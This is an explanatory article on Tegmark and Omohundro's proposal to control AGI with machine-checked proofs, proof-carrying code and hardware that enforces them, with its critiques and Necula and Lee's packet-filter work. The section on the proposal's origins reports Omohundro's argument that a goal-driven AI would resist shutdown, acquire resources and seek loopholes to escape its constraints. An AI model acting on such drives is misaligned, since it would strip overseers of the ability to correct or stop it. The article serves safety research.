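# Provably safe systems: proof-carrying code, provably compliant hardware and provable contracts

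## What Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023

A provably safe system is a program, machine or institution with a mathematical proof that it follows a stated rule. The phrase also refers to a proposal for controlling powerful artificial intelligence, which Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Steve Omohundro, a physicist and AI researcher, published in September 2023. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people can, and do not want human safety to depend on such a system having good intentions. Under their plan, chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and dangerous machines would check a formal rule before acting. AI systems would write the programs and the proofs, and a program short enough for people to read would check the result. *Provably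 Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls this the only path to controllable AGI.

Most of the plan's vocabulary comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving that programs have certain properties. A very small program is enough to introduce these terms.

### Proofs about programs

The first worked example in the beginner's guide to Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, is a program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. The program returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. The guide pairs it with one property, that the result is never negative. In Dafny, this is written as `ensures 0 <= y`, where y is the result.

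A proof covers all of the infinitely many whole numbers at once by reasoning about the code. Most programmers would instead test the program on a few, such as 3, −7 and 0, and get 3, 7 and 0, but those results give no information about numbers nobody tried. The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is positive. Otherwise, it returns x, which is already zero or more. The property therefore holds for every input.

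A specification is the property written in a formal language. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe it as the types of a function's inputs and outputs plus the conditions the function must satisfy. These are either preconditions, which must hold before the function runs, or postconditions, which must hold when it finishes. The absolute-value program has one postcondition and needs no precondition because it works for any whole number.

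A formal proof spells out an argument, such as the two-case one above, so that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule of logic. A computer program called a proof checker, or kernel, can then check it line by line. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system, as modelled, meets its specification in every case the model allows.

Even here, the proof is valid only for the code as modelled in Dafny, where whole numbers have no size limit. In Java, an ordinary whole number has to fit into 32 bits, and the same code returns a negative result for exactly one input, −2,147,483,648, because its positive counterpart is one too large to store.

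A proof also establishes only what the specification states. If the specification for an absolute value program says only that "the result is never negative", a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. The Dafny guide therefore adds a second condition, that the result must equal either x or −x, and only the absolute value meets both.

Verification tools differ in how much of the proof the user has to write. With Dafny, the programmer writes the specification and the code, and an automatic solver looks for the proof, sometimes with hints. With a proof assistant such as Lean, the user builds the proof with commands that the software checks. In both cases, the finished product includes a specification and a proof as well as the code. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write verified code, requires a model to produce all three, whereas ordinary coding tests require only code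 that passes a finite set of checks.

Very little software comes with a proof because, as Bursuc and colleagues explain, proving a program correct takes people much more work than writing it. As an example of what testing misses, they cite a security hole in Bash, a standard component of Unix systems, that went unnoticed for 25 years.

Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can remove the labour problem because proofs are much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a valid one can be extremely hard. Checking a proof takes time proportional to its length, and one checker they point to, for a system called Metamath, is about 300 lines of Python. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, Tegmark (2023) compared a valid proof to a needle in a haystack because it is hard to find but anyone can confirm it once it is found.

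This asymmetry determines how the proposal divides the work. People write the specification, with AI helping them notice properties they forgot. AI writes the code and the proof, both of which may be too long for anyone to read, but it must not write the checker. To trust the result, a person therefore has to understand only the specification and the checker, which is a few hundred lines long.

### The five terms

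Tegmark and Omohundro define their five main terms in both the running text and a summary table, and the two versions sometimes differ.

| Term | Running text | Summary table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provably compliant system | Hardware, software, a social system or a combination that provably meets a formal specification | The same |
| Provably compliant hardware | Physical hardware whose operation a provable contract governs | Hardware that provably meets a formal specification |
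| Proof-carrying code | Software that contains a proof of its own compliance | Software that outputs such a proof on demand |
| Provable contract | A rule on physical actions, which secure hardware checks before the action happens | Secure hardware that controls actions by checking a formal specification |
| Provable meta-contract | Formal limits on how people create or change other provable contracts | Secure hardware that controls the creation and updating of other provable contracts |

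The table and the text do disagree about hardware. The table gives the example of a lock that opens if and only if someone uses the correct key. A purely mechanical lock would meet the table's definition if someone proved that it behaves this way. The text's definition also requires that a provable contract, itself a piece of secure hardware, control when the lock may open. The table's definition is broader and fits the example better. In the press, The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* repeats the table's definitions almost word for word.

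George Necula developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro use the term in its natural sense in their running text, where the proof travels with the program. A chip can then check the proof before it executes any instructions. If the program instead outputs its proof on demand, something has to run to produce the proof, which is awkward for a chip meant to run only proven code. Tegmark and Omohundro do not discuss the difference, but the rest of their plan works more simply with the first meaning.

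The name "provable contract" comes from blockchain smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a transaction when coded conditions hold. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical devices, including drones, robots, factories, and the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run most AI. Before the device acts, secure hardware checks that the action complies with the contract's rules. The evidence of compliance might be a cryptographic signature, the proof attached to a piece of code, or a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A provable contract is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, rather than rely on people's fear of what a court will do, as an ordinary contract does.

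Rules sometimes need to change, and meta-contracts govern how. A meta-contract might set the voting procedure for amending a contract, or require every contract to respect local law. At the top level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values and binds all the others.

A GPU that is provably compliant hardware should be able to run only proof-carrying code that meets the GPU's specification. Software on that chip could no more get around this restriction than break a law of physics. A large program can consist of packages and subroutines that each have their own proof, so nobody has to prove the whole program at once.

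### Three steps from learning to locked hardware

The route that Tegmark and Omohundro sketch has three steps.

1. Use AI to discover algorithms and knowledge.
2. Use AI to turn these into proof-carrying code.
3. Establish a global industry standard under which hardware and operating systems run only code that proves its own compliance.

Step 1 is mostly what AI companies already do. Neural networks learn very well, but they store what they learn as a mass of numbers that nobody can read as a procedure. Step 2 is meant to extract that knowledge. A capable AI might write down what it knows as ordinary code, or a second AI might examine the first one's network and work out which algorithm it has learned, a line of research called mechanistic interpretability. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the powerful programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, because the insides of a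 language model look too messy to verify. They call this expectation controversial.

In step 3, the specification that code must meet would depend on the risk, with stricter demands where the code could do more harm. The operating system would also be proof-carrying code, and it could keep a record of the proofs it had checked so that each program would need checking only once. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the policy to drug regulation. A drug company must satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration before it may sell a new drug, and an AI developer would likewise have to show that a system meets safety standards that society has agreed on. Unlike in drug regulation, the hardware would enforce the standards, because governments would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build chips that cannot run non-compliant code.

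### One attack, several checkpoints

To show the parts working together, Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a scenario from *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which the Center for AI Safety published in 2023. A terrorist group tries to use AGI to create and release a dangerous virus. In a world of provably safe infrastructure the group would meet a checkpoint at every stage:

- **Design software** would not produce a biological design without a proof that it is safe for humans.
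- **Data centre chips** would not execute an AI program without a safety certificate.
- **Chip factories** would not sell GPUs that lack provable safety checks.
- **DNA synthesisers** would not operate without a proof of safety.
- **Drones** would not fly without one either.

The AI model's character is not on this list. The plan would stop the group even if its model had no scruples, provided that the checkpoints hold and the group cannot get equipment that lacks them. Chip factories are on the list because of the second condition. A rule about which programs a GPU may run achieves little if someone else is selling GPUs without the rule.

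### What to secure first

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest rebuilding systems in stages, starting with nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories, where an attack by a hostile AGI could do the most damage. Next come the GPUs that run AGI, the factories that make those GPUs, and the factories' supply chains. Whoever controls the supply of advanced chips can also limit how fast the most capable AI advances.

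Alongside this ranking, they list work that could start immediately because the specifications are easy to write. Nobody knows how to express "don't drive humanity extinct" in a formal language, but "nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials" is much easier. The list covers computer security, blockchains, privacy protocols such as those behind encrypted messaging, and critical infrastructure. They think the existing standard for critical infrastructure is low, citing a report that the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

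### Where the proposal came from

Tegmark and Omohundro came to the proposal by different routes. Omohundro's began with a talk in Memphis in March 2008, which he later published as a transcript (Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*). He asked his audience to imagine a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. The robot cannot win games if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power, energy and matter would help it play, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives no weight to the people who lose out. Omohundro held that almost any goal would lead a sufficiently powerful system to behave the same way. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he sorted these tendencies into self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

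In the 2008 talk, Omohundro argued that if changing its own code served a system's goals, the system would treat any barrier as one more problem to solve. Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, proposed a better barrier, which was to use formal methods to build systems that are limited but provably safe. (Tegmark and Omohundro date this paper to 2013, when the preprint went online; the journal version appeared in July 2014.) An excerpt, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), gives examples of what early systems should provably do: run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints survive it. These systems would then help to design more powerful successors and prove them safe. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive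 way forward* (2013) compares them to the wooden frame that holds up a stone arch until the arch can stand by itself.

In 2013, Omohundro wanted a system's goals to favour its constraints, in addition to the safety proof, because a system motivated to break out would look for places where the mathematical model didn't match reality. In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro call work on an AI's goals valuable but inadequate. They emphasise instead that anyone can check a proof, whether or not the AI that wrote it is aligned with human interests.

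Tegmark came to the subject through the problem of understanding neural networks. In July 2018 he gave a talk titled "Intelligible Intelligence" at a large AI conference in Stockholm. According to one attendee's notes, *Impressions and Links from IJCAI, ECAI 2018* (2018), he argued that it is hard to trust an AI that nobody understands, and that better understanding would make AI easier to steer. A research grant with the same title began that month. The grant page, Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Intelligible Intelligence*, describes the core task as developing an algorithm that converts neural networks into the simplest possible ordinary code, which people could read or verification software could analyse. This task is an early form of step 2 of the later plan.

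The two lines of work came together at a conference on mechanistic interpretability at MIT in May 2023. In his talk there, *Provably Safe AGI*, Omohundro (2023) called existing alignment methods important but too "soft" to give hard guarantees, and outlined a network of proven contracts instead. The joint paper followed four months later.

Tegmark and Omohundro have both kept to the plan since. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, place it within a wider family of approaches that a larger group had named "Guaranteed Safe AI" that May. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a second talk with that title, calls the same division of labour "vericoding", in which a person writes the specification, an AI writes the code and the proof, and a small checker verifies the proof. He also states more bluntly a point that he and Omohundro had once called controversial, that people should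 stop assuming they will deploy their most powerful neural networks at all. He says that if a brilliant researcher invented a new way to steer a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put the researcher at the controls.

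## The argument that only proof can be trusted against a superhuman adversary

The claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI rests on an argument that Tegmark and Omohundro spread over several parts of their paper. It comes to five steps:

1. However intelligent an AI becomes, it cannot prove a false statement or do something provably impossible.
2. Tests can reveal flaws in a system, but they can never show that it has none.
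3. If a safety property of a computer system has no proof, then there must be some way to violate it.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will exploit it.
5. Therefore only systems with a proof of safety are safe.

The first two steps need only small corrections. The third is true of finite machines but much weaker than it sounds, and the fourth is often a sensible assumption but sometimes false.

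### Proof compared with testing

A logic is sound if its rules lead only from true statements to true statements. In a sound logic, a valid proof from true axioms has a true conclusion, whoever wrote it. Even a superintelligence could not prove from true axioms that 7 is even.

People do publish faulty proofs, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) describes a digital signature scheme that its designers published in 2007 with a proof of security. Two years later, other researchers showed the scheme was easy to break. The four-page proof contained an error nobody had noticed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* concludes that such errors limit how much confidence any proof can give.

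Machine checking raises that limit a great deal. When people check a proof, every extra step is another chance to miss a mistake. MIRI quotes a 2005 comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its researchers, that in a consistent formal system, a proof with thousands of steps deserves as much trust as one with ten. The remaining risk is that the checker or the axioms are faulty.

Tegmark and Omohundro write that evaluations are necessary but not sufficient for safety. The exception is testing every possible input, which amounts to a proof. The absolute-value program in Java has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, so a computer could try them all in seconds and find the one that gives a wrong answer. But a function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4×10^38 possible input pairs, too many for any computer to try.

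Testers who cannot try every input can still estimate how often a program fails. If it passes N tests on randomly drawn inputs, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N, so three million passes put the rate below one in a million. That bound is useful when inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them. The Java program would almost certainly pass three million random tests, yet an attacker who had read the code could make it fail on the first attempt by entering the one bad number.

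The best part of the argument is that an adversary can turn a very rare failure into a certain one. Tegmark and Omohundro apply this to language models, citing a theoretical result that if training makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it, prompts can still bring it out.

### What Gödel's completeness theorem adds

Tegmark and Omohundro base their third step on the completeness theorem, which the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1929. The theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic for statements about "all" or "some" objects of a kind. A model of a set of axioms is any mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. Gödel showed that if a statement is true in every model of a set of axioms, it can be proved from those axioms. So if a statement can't be proved from the axioms, it is false in at least one of their models.

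Under Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list, and that covers ordinary arithmetic, leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. This is compatible with his completeness theorem because axioms can have more than one model. A statement about whole numbers may be true of the ordinary numbers but false in another structure that obeys the same axioms.

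For a machine with unlimited memory, this breaks the third step. A program could search for a contradiction in the usual axioms of arithmetic and open a valve if it finds one. Assuming the axioms are consistent, the valve never opens. But the axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so they cannot prove that the valve stays shut. By the completeness theorem, there is a model in which the valve opens, but only after a "number" of steps larger than every ordinary number, which no real machine could reach. The safety property has no proof from these axioms, yet there is no way to violate it.

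Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by pointing out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. For a fully described finite machine they are right, and a simple search shows why without any help from Gödel:

1. Mark the machine's starting state.
2. Mark every state that the machine can reach in one step from a marked state, whatever input arrives.
3. Repeat until no new states turn up, which must happen eventually because there are finitely many.

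If the search marks a forbidden state, the steps leading to it are a violating run. Otherwise, the list of marked states is a proof of safety, because the machine's starting state is on the list, no step leads off it, and no state on it is forbidden.

A crossing with two traffic lights, each red or green, has four states, and the forbidden one is both lights green. The controller starts with both red, may turn one light green, and must turn it red again before doing anything else. The search marks three states and stops without reaching the forbidden one, so the crossing is safe. If a faulty rule lets a pedestrian's button turn the second light green while the first is still green, the search reaches the forbidden state in two steps.

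The difficulty is the number of states. Two lights need two bits of memory, and every further bit doubles the number of states. A machine with 300 bits, enough to store about 38 letters of text, has 2^300 or about 2×10^90 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of chess, which has about 10^44 positions. A computer could in principle work out the right answer to every one, but in practice there are too many for any computer to get through.

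A good proof can avoid listing states, as the two-case proof about absolute values did for infinitely many numbers, but a short proof may not exist. Gumbau Mezquita points out that checking even a single finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most computer scientists doubt, some safe machines have a proof of safety in Gödel's sense but none of manageable length.

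The completeness theorem is about cases where no proof exists, but a regulator, or a chip that controls whether a program runs, can only detect that nobody has found one.

### McCluskey's review and Omohundro's reply

Peter McCluskey raised a similar objection in October 2023, when he reviewed the paper on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He thought the completeness argument went "a bit too far". In his view, it works if people ask for exactly the properties they need and the search for proofs has unlimited computing power. He expected people to ask for the wrong properties. If they ask for more than safety requires, a safe system may lack a proof, and if they ask for too little, an unsafe system may have one.

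The model of the machine causes a similar problem. As a precaution, engineers often let a model include sensor readings that never occur in practice. A run that violates the specification in the model may therefore be impossible on the real machine.

McCluskey was bothered most by a conflict within the plan. Developers have to run a neural network to train it, before anyone has proved anything about it. A strict rule that powerful chips run only proven code would therefore seem to forbid the learning that the plan's first step depends on. One possible solution he suggested is to prove that nothing can leave the training run except through the process that checks for safety. He still estimated about a 50% chance that the strategy would significantly reduce AI risk if the world coordinated to require it.

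Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark want an absolute foundation of trust, and that only mathematical proof and the laws of physics offer absolute guarantees. He added that simple, coarse rules should be enough to prevent the worst outcomes. Such rules are easier to get right, so they would help with McCluskey's worry about asking for the wrong properties. The rest of the reply defends proofs that people have, but McCluskey was asking what follows when they have none. A guarantee from physics also differs in kind from a mathematical proof. People know the laws of physics from experiments, so a guarantee about a physical device is only as good as the physical model behind it.

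### Flaws that nobody can find

The fourth step assumes that a capable adversary will find a violation if there is one, but some violations, like some proofs, are impossible to find in practice because there are too many possibilities to search. Consider a vault that opens only for a random 256-bit key. The property "no thief ever opens this vault" is false, because a thief could guess the key. But there are about 10^77 keys, and a thief who tried 10^24 of them every second would need more than 10^45 years to try them all. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because the key is random and each wrong guess rules out only that one key.

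Tegmark and Omohundro's own plan relies on flaws of this kind being hard to find. Their provable contracts check cryptographic signatures, and for any signature scheme, some string of bits is a successful forgery. The signatures offer protection because that string is hard to find, and this difficulty rests on assumptions that nobody has proved. Tegmark and Omohundro could prove a narrower property, that the device acts only when it receives a valid signature, but keeping thieves out would still depend on a separate claim about what thieves can guess or compute.

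Most software flaws are easier to find than a random key, because the code contains clues. Anyone who read the right lines of Bash closely enough could have found its security flaw. It is prudent to assume that a strong attacker will find any flaw in ordinary software.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics of the proposal argue that verifying advanced AI is mathematically impossible. They usually start from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It covers properties of what a program computes, rather than of its text (such as its length), that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has such a property.

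*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, shows how this applies to safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program, whether it will ever do something unsafe. Take any harmless program Q, and write a new one that runs Q and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe if and only if Q eventually finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any such Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues had concluded from an argument of this kind that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence will be contained.

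An asymmetry like the one in testing also applies here. The introductory article *Rice's Theorem* explains that a computer can confirm that a program gives an answer for at least one input by running it on all inputs in parallel and waiting, but if the program never gives an answer, the computer may wait forever.

The theorem is about arbitrary programs, but engineers only need to prove things about the programs they build. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. *Design, Implement and Verify* adds that if Rice's theorem ruled out verified AI, it would rule out all useful software too. Programmers develop a program together with their understanding of why it works, rather than starting with a random program and hoping to prove it correct. Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection and assume that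 a superintelligence could run any program. CSER replies that people could build a superintelligence that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

Proof-carrying code is a standard way around Rice's theorem. Sofia University's *Rice's theorem* describes the method as accepting only programs that come with extra information proving them correct, or that follow a restricted form. A chip with this rule only has to check whether the attached proof is valid, rather than decide whether an unfamiliar program is safe. It will refuse many safe programs, which developers must then rewrite or do without.

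Gumbau Mezquita tries to extend the impossibility result to systems that modify themselves. He proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will survive a system's next change to itself. But the theorem assumes an update method that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A safe machine that installs a new version only after checking a proof that the version is safe never makes such an update, so the theorem does not apply to it. Gumbau Mezquita includes proof-carrying code in a list of containment strategies that give up something such as generality or speed.

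*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims that no fixed verifier can certify all rule-abiding behaviour above a certain complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The theorem covers statements of the form "x obeys the policy and x has complexity greater than n", which cannot be proved once n is large enough. This is due to the complexity condition alone, because Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system cannot prove any string to be more complex than some fixed threshold. Proving that x obeys the policy may be easy. For example, if the policy is that a car stays below 50 km/h, a checker can confirm compliance from the speed log, however complex the log is. Hasan ends by recommending that AI systems attach proofs to their outputs, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro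 want.

### Doubts that anyone can prove an advanced AI safe

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, accepts that Rice's theorem does not apply to programs designed for safety, but doubts that the first AGI will be one of them. He observes that a top machine learning conference draws about 10,000 people and its safety workshop about 100, and infers that 1% of researchers work on safety. Even if they are ten times as productive as the others, he estimates only a 9% chance that they build the first AGI, which leaves a 91% chance that it will be "arbitrary". This estimate is a guess about who will build AGI first, and a program written by someone uninterested in safety is still not arbitrary in Rice's sense. Tegmark and Omohundro would also say that it doesn't matter who writes the program if the chips can't run unproven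 code.

Another of his arguments uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true. An AI might therefore be unable to prove that a successor using the same logic is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro's design partly avoids this problem because people choose the logic and the checker, so the AI does not have to prove its own logic sound. People still have to trust that logic without a proof from within it.

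Yampolskiy expects that people can at best achieve a "probabilistically safe" system, which he does not consider good enough when human survival is at stake. Tegmark and Omohundro hold safety to much the same standard, but they conclude that people must build systems with proofs, while Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can fully control advanced AI.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped found the OpenCog project, explained his doubts in an October 2010 essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He argued that a proof about an AI running on a real computer depends on current physics, which physicists sometimes revise. He also suspected that high intelligence on a realistic amount of hardware requires some fundamental unpredictability. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power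 to build. He preferred to build simple early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, study their behavior, and develop a theory from the results.

Goertzel strongly suspects this but offers no proof, and his objection applies to only part of the proposal. He doubts that anyone can prove how a general intelligence will behave, but a provable contract needs a proof only about the device that checks the AI's requests. A DNA synthesiser, for example, can refuse an unapproved order even if nobody understands the AI that sent it. His doubts do apply fully to Tegmark and Omohundro's more ambitious hope for "proof-carrying AGI", which would provably never lie or invent a bioweapon.

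### Whether proof is the only path

Many safety engineers would settle for less than certainty and combine several imperfect safeguards. If an attacker must get past four independent barriers that each stop 90% of attempts, only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds on average. But an attacker who can try 10,000 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The barriers may also not be independent, since one flaw in a shared chip design could defeat all four. Repeated attempts do not improve an attacker's odds against a proven barrier, as long as the model used in the proof is accurate. This justifies including proof among the layers, but not relying on it alone.

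MIRI takes almost this view. It describes proofs as a source of extra confidence that complements testing, and its staff try to avoid the phrase "provably friendly" because people take it to mean a 100% guarantee. Its slogan for AI with the right goals begins modestly with "If we prove it correct, it might work", but adds that without a proof the AI definitely won't work. That second claim goes as far beyond the evidence as "only path" does. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* accepts rough estimates of failure rates but not guarantees of zero failures in the physical world.

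Tegmark and Omohundro have a second argument, which does not depend on Gödel. They concede that infrastructure could be provably safe in theory without anyone having written down or checked the proofs, but they argue that people would then have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. This argument is more persuasive than the one from Gödel, because a machine-checked proof is unusually hard to fake. It supports preferring proof wherever people can get one, but it does not show that every unproven system is unsafe.

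The argument establishes that proof is the strongest protection available against an attacker who chooses the inputs, provided someone can state the right property, model the system accurately and find the proof. It does not establish that proof is the "only path", because a system can be safe without a proof that anyone could find, and some flaws are beyond any attacker's reach. *Mathematics for Safe AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), comes closer to the weaker claim, calling mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored" foundation for verifying AI. The weaker claim is also a reason for engineers to design critical systems so that short proofs exist, since finding a proof for a system built without one in mind may be hopeless.

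Tegmark and Omohundro's practical demands are already closer to the weaker claim. Their list of research problems includes methods for proving that the probability of bad outcomes is below a specified limit. In his December 2023 talk, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with at least quantitative safety bounds, just as drug makers have to know what percentage of patients will suffer side effects. Drug companies get those percentages from clinical trials, which are a form of testing.

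## How proof-carrying code works

A chip that runs only proven programs needs a quick way to check that the proof attached to a program is valid and applies to that program. Necula and Lee, two computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, built a system that does this and described it in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They wanted to let users install their own machine code inside an operating system's kernel, the core program that controls the whole computer. Code runs fast there, but one bad instruction can overwrite the kernel's data.

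An operating system can protect itself by checking each memory access a program makes as it runs, which slows the program down. It can instead accept only code digitally signed by a trusted developer, but a signature shows only where code came from, and a trusted developer can still sign unsafe code. Necula and Lee had the developer prove in advance that every memory check would succeed, so the operating system can leave the checks out.

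### From safety policy to running code

The host is the computer that will run the code, and the producer is whoever supplies it. They go through five steps:

1. The host publishes a safety policy. This consists of a precondition (what the host guarantees whenever it calls the code), a set of logical rules that proofs may use, and a program known as a verification-condition generator.
2. The producer writes the machine code and annotates it where the generator needs help, which is mainly at loops.
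3. The producer runs the generator on the code. It outputs a logical formula, the verification condition. If that formula is true, the code cannot break the policy.
4. The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the code.
5. The host runs its own copy of the generator on the code it receives, and checks that the attached proof proves the resulting formula. If it does, the host runs the code with no further checks.

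The host has to work out for itself which formula the proof must establish. If it accepted a formula from the producer, an attacker could send a destructive program with a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 1 + 1 = 2.

Necula and Lee define "breaking the policy" exactly by describing an imaginary version of the DEC Alpha, the processor they used. It works like the real one, except that it checks every address before reading or writing there and gets stuck if the policy forbids the access. They proved that a program never gets stuck on the imaginary machine if its formula has a proof and the precondition holds at the start. The real Alpha makes no such checks, but it runs such a program the same way because every check would have succeeded.

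### Reading one element of an array

The following example is modelled on Necula and Lee's policy, with simplified instructions. An array of 8-byte numbers is stored in memory. The processor's registers, which are small numbered storage slots, hold the values the program uses. The array starts at the address in r1 and is r2 bytes long. The program is meant to give the host the number that begins r3 bytes from the start of the array, but that position may be past the array's end. The notation rd(a) means that the program may read address a.

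The precondition has two parts:

- r3 is a multiple of 8.
- For every i that is a multiple of 8 with 0 ≤ i < r2, rd(r1 + i) holds.

The program has four lines. The right-hand column gives the condition that must hold for the program to run safely from that line onwards.

| Line | Instruction | Condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | If r3 ≥ r2, jump to line 4 | If r3 < r2, then rd(r1 + r3) |
| 2 | Put r1 + r3 in r4 | rd(r1 + r3) |
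| 3 | Load the number at address r4 into r0 | rd(r4) |
| 4 | Return to the host | True |

The generator fills in the conditions from the bottom up. Nothing can go wrong after line 4, so its condition is "true". Line 3 reads address r4, so r4 has to be readable. Line 2 puts r1 + r3 into r4, so its condition is the one for line 3 with r4 replaced by r1 + r3. Line 1 skips to the end when r3 is at least r2, so the condition for line 2 has to hold only when r3 is smaller.

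The verification condition says that the precondition must imply the condition for line 1, whatever numbers the registers hold. With Pre standing for the precondition, it is:

∀ r1, r2, r3: Pre ⇒ (r3 < r2 ⇒ rd(r1 + r3))

The proof is short:

1. Assume that the precondition holds and that r3 < r2.
2. This machine treats register values as whole numbers from zero up, so 0 ≤ r3.
3. By the first part of the precondition, r3 is a multiple of 8.
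4. So r3 meets every requirement that the second part of the precondition places on i. Putting r3 in place of i gives rd(r1 + r3), as required.

If an attacker or a careless programmer changes "r3 ≥ r2" on line 1 to "r3 > r2", the program reads past the end of the array when r3 equals r2. The host computes a formula from the altered code that contains r3 ≤ r2 instead of r3 < r2, so the old proof no longer fits. Nobody can supply a new one, because the precondition doesn't permit reading position 64 of a 64-byte array. Any altered program that the host still accepts also obeys the policy.

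The program performs the check in line 1 each time it runs, but a proof can sometimes make such checks unnecessary. If the host also guarantees that the array is at least 64 bytes long, a program that always reads position 8 can drop line 1, since 8 < 64 ≤ r2.

However, memory safety is a weak property. If line 2 put r1 alone into r4, the program would always return the first number in the array, no matter which one the host asked for. It would still pass the safety check, because reading the first number is allowed.

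The generator cannot simply work backwards through a loop, because the last line leads back to the first. The producer therefore has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches a certain point in the loop. In a loop that steps through the array, one invariant is that the current position is a multiple of 8. The invariant divides the loop into straight-line sections, which the generator can handle one at a time.

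Necula and Lee wrote the invariants by hand for a routine that computes a checksum, a number used to detect errors in network data. The routine had 39 instructions and ran twice as fast as the standard version in the kernel, and the host took 3.6 milliseconds to check its proof. They considered invariants the main obstacle to generating proofs automatically. They warned that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of the program, though this had not happened in their examples.

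Their proof checker is only about five pages of C. It uses a notation in which each proof is an expression and the statement it proves is that expression's type. Checking a proof then means checking that its expression has the right type, which is a simple and well-understood procedure.

### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the scheme on packet filters, which are small programs that select which packets of data arriving from a network to pass to an application. Their policy let a filter read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and write only to the scratch area. A filter could jump forwards but not backwards, which guaranteed that it would finish.

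They wrote four filters by hand in the Alpha's assembly language, a readable form of machine code. IP, ARP and TCP in the table are network protocols.

| Filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (milliseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
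| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Necula and Lee's theorem prover, which they admit was a toy, took 5 to 10 seconds to find each one. At first it sometimes got stuck until they gave it another fact about arithmetic, for example that a number greater than zero is also at least zero.

They then ran the filters on 200,000 packets recorded from a busy network at their university and compared them with filters that did the same job under three established methods. The Berkeley Packet Filter interprets a filter written in a restricted language and checks its memory accesses as it runs. Software fault isolation inserts checks into the machine code. Modula-3 is a programming language whose safe subset rules out illegal memory accesses, partly through checks the compiler adds.

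The proof-carrying filters were the fastest, running about ten times as fast as the Berkeley filters and about 25% faster than those with software fault isolation. They were also faster than the filters written in Modula-3, because the Modula-3 compiler kept some needless checks. Programmers could not specify that every packet has at least 64 bytes.

The host had to check the proof-carrying filters' proofs before running them. For the TCP filter, the time saved made up for the time spent checking after 1,200 packets compared with the Berkeley version, 10,500 compared with Modula-3 and 28,000 compared with software fault isolation. The network carried about 1,000 packets a second, so even 28,000 packets took only about half a minute.

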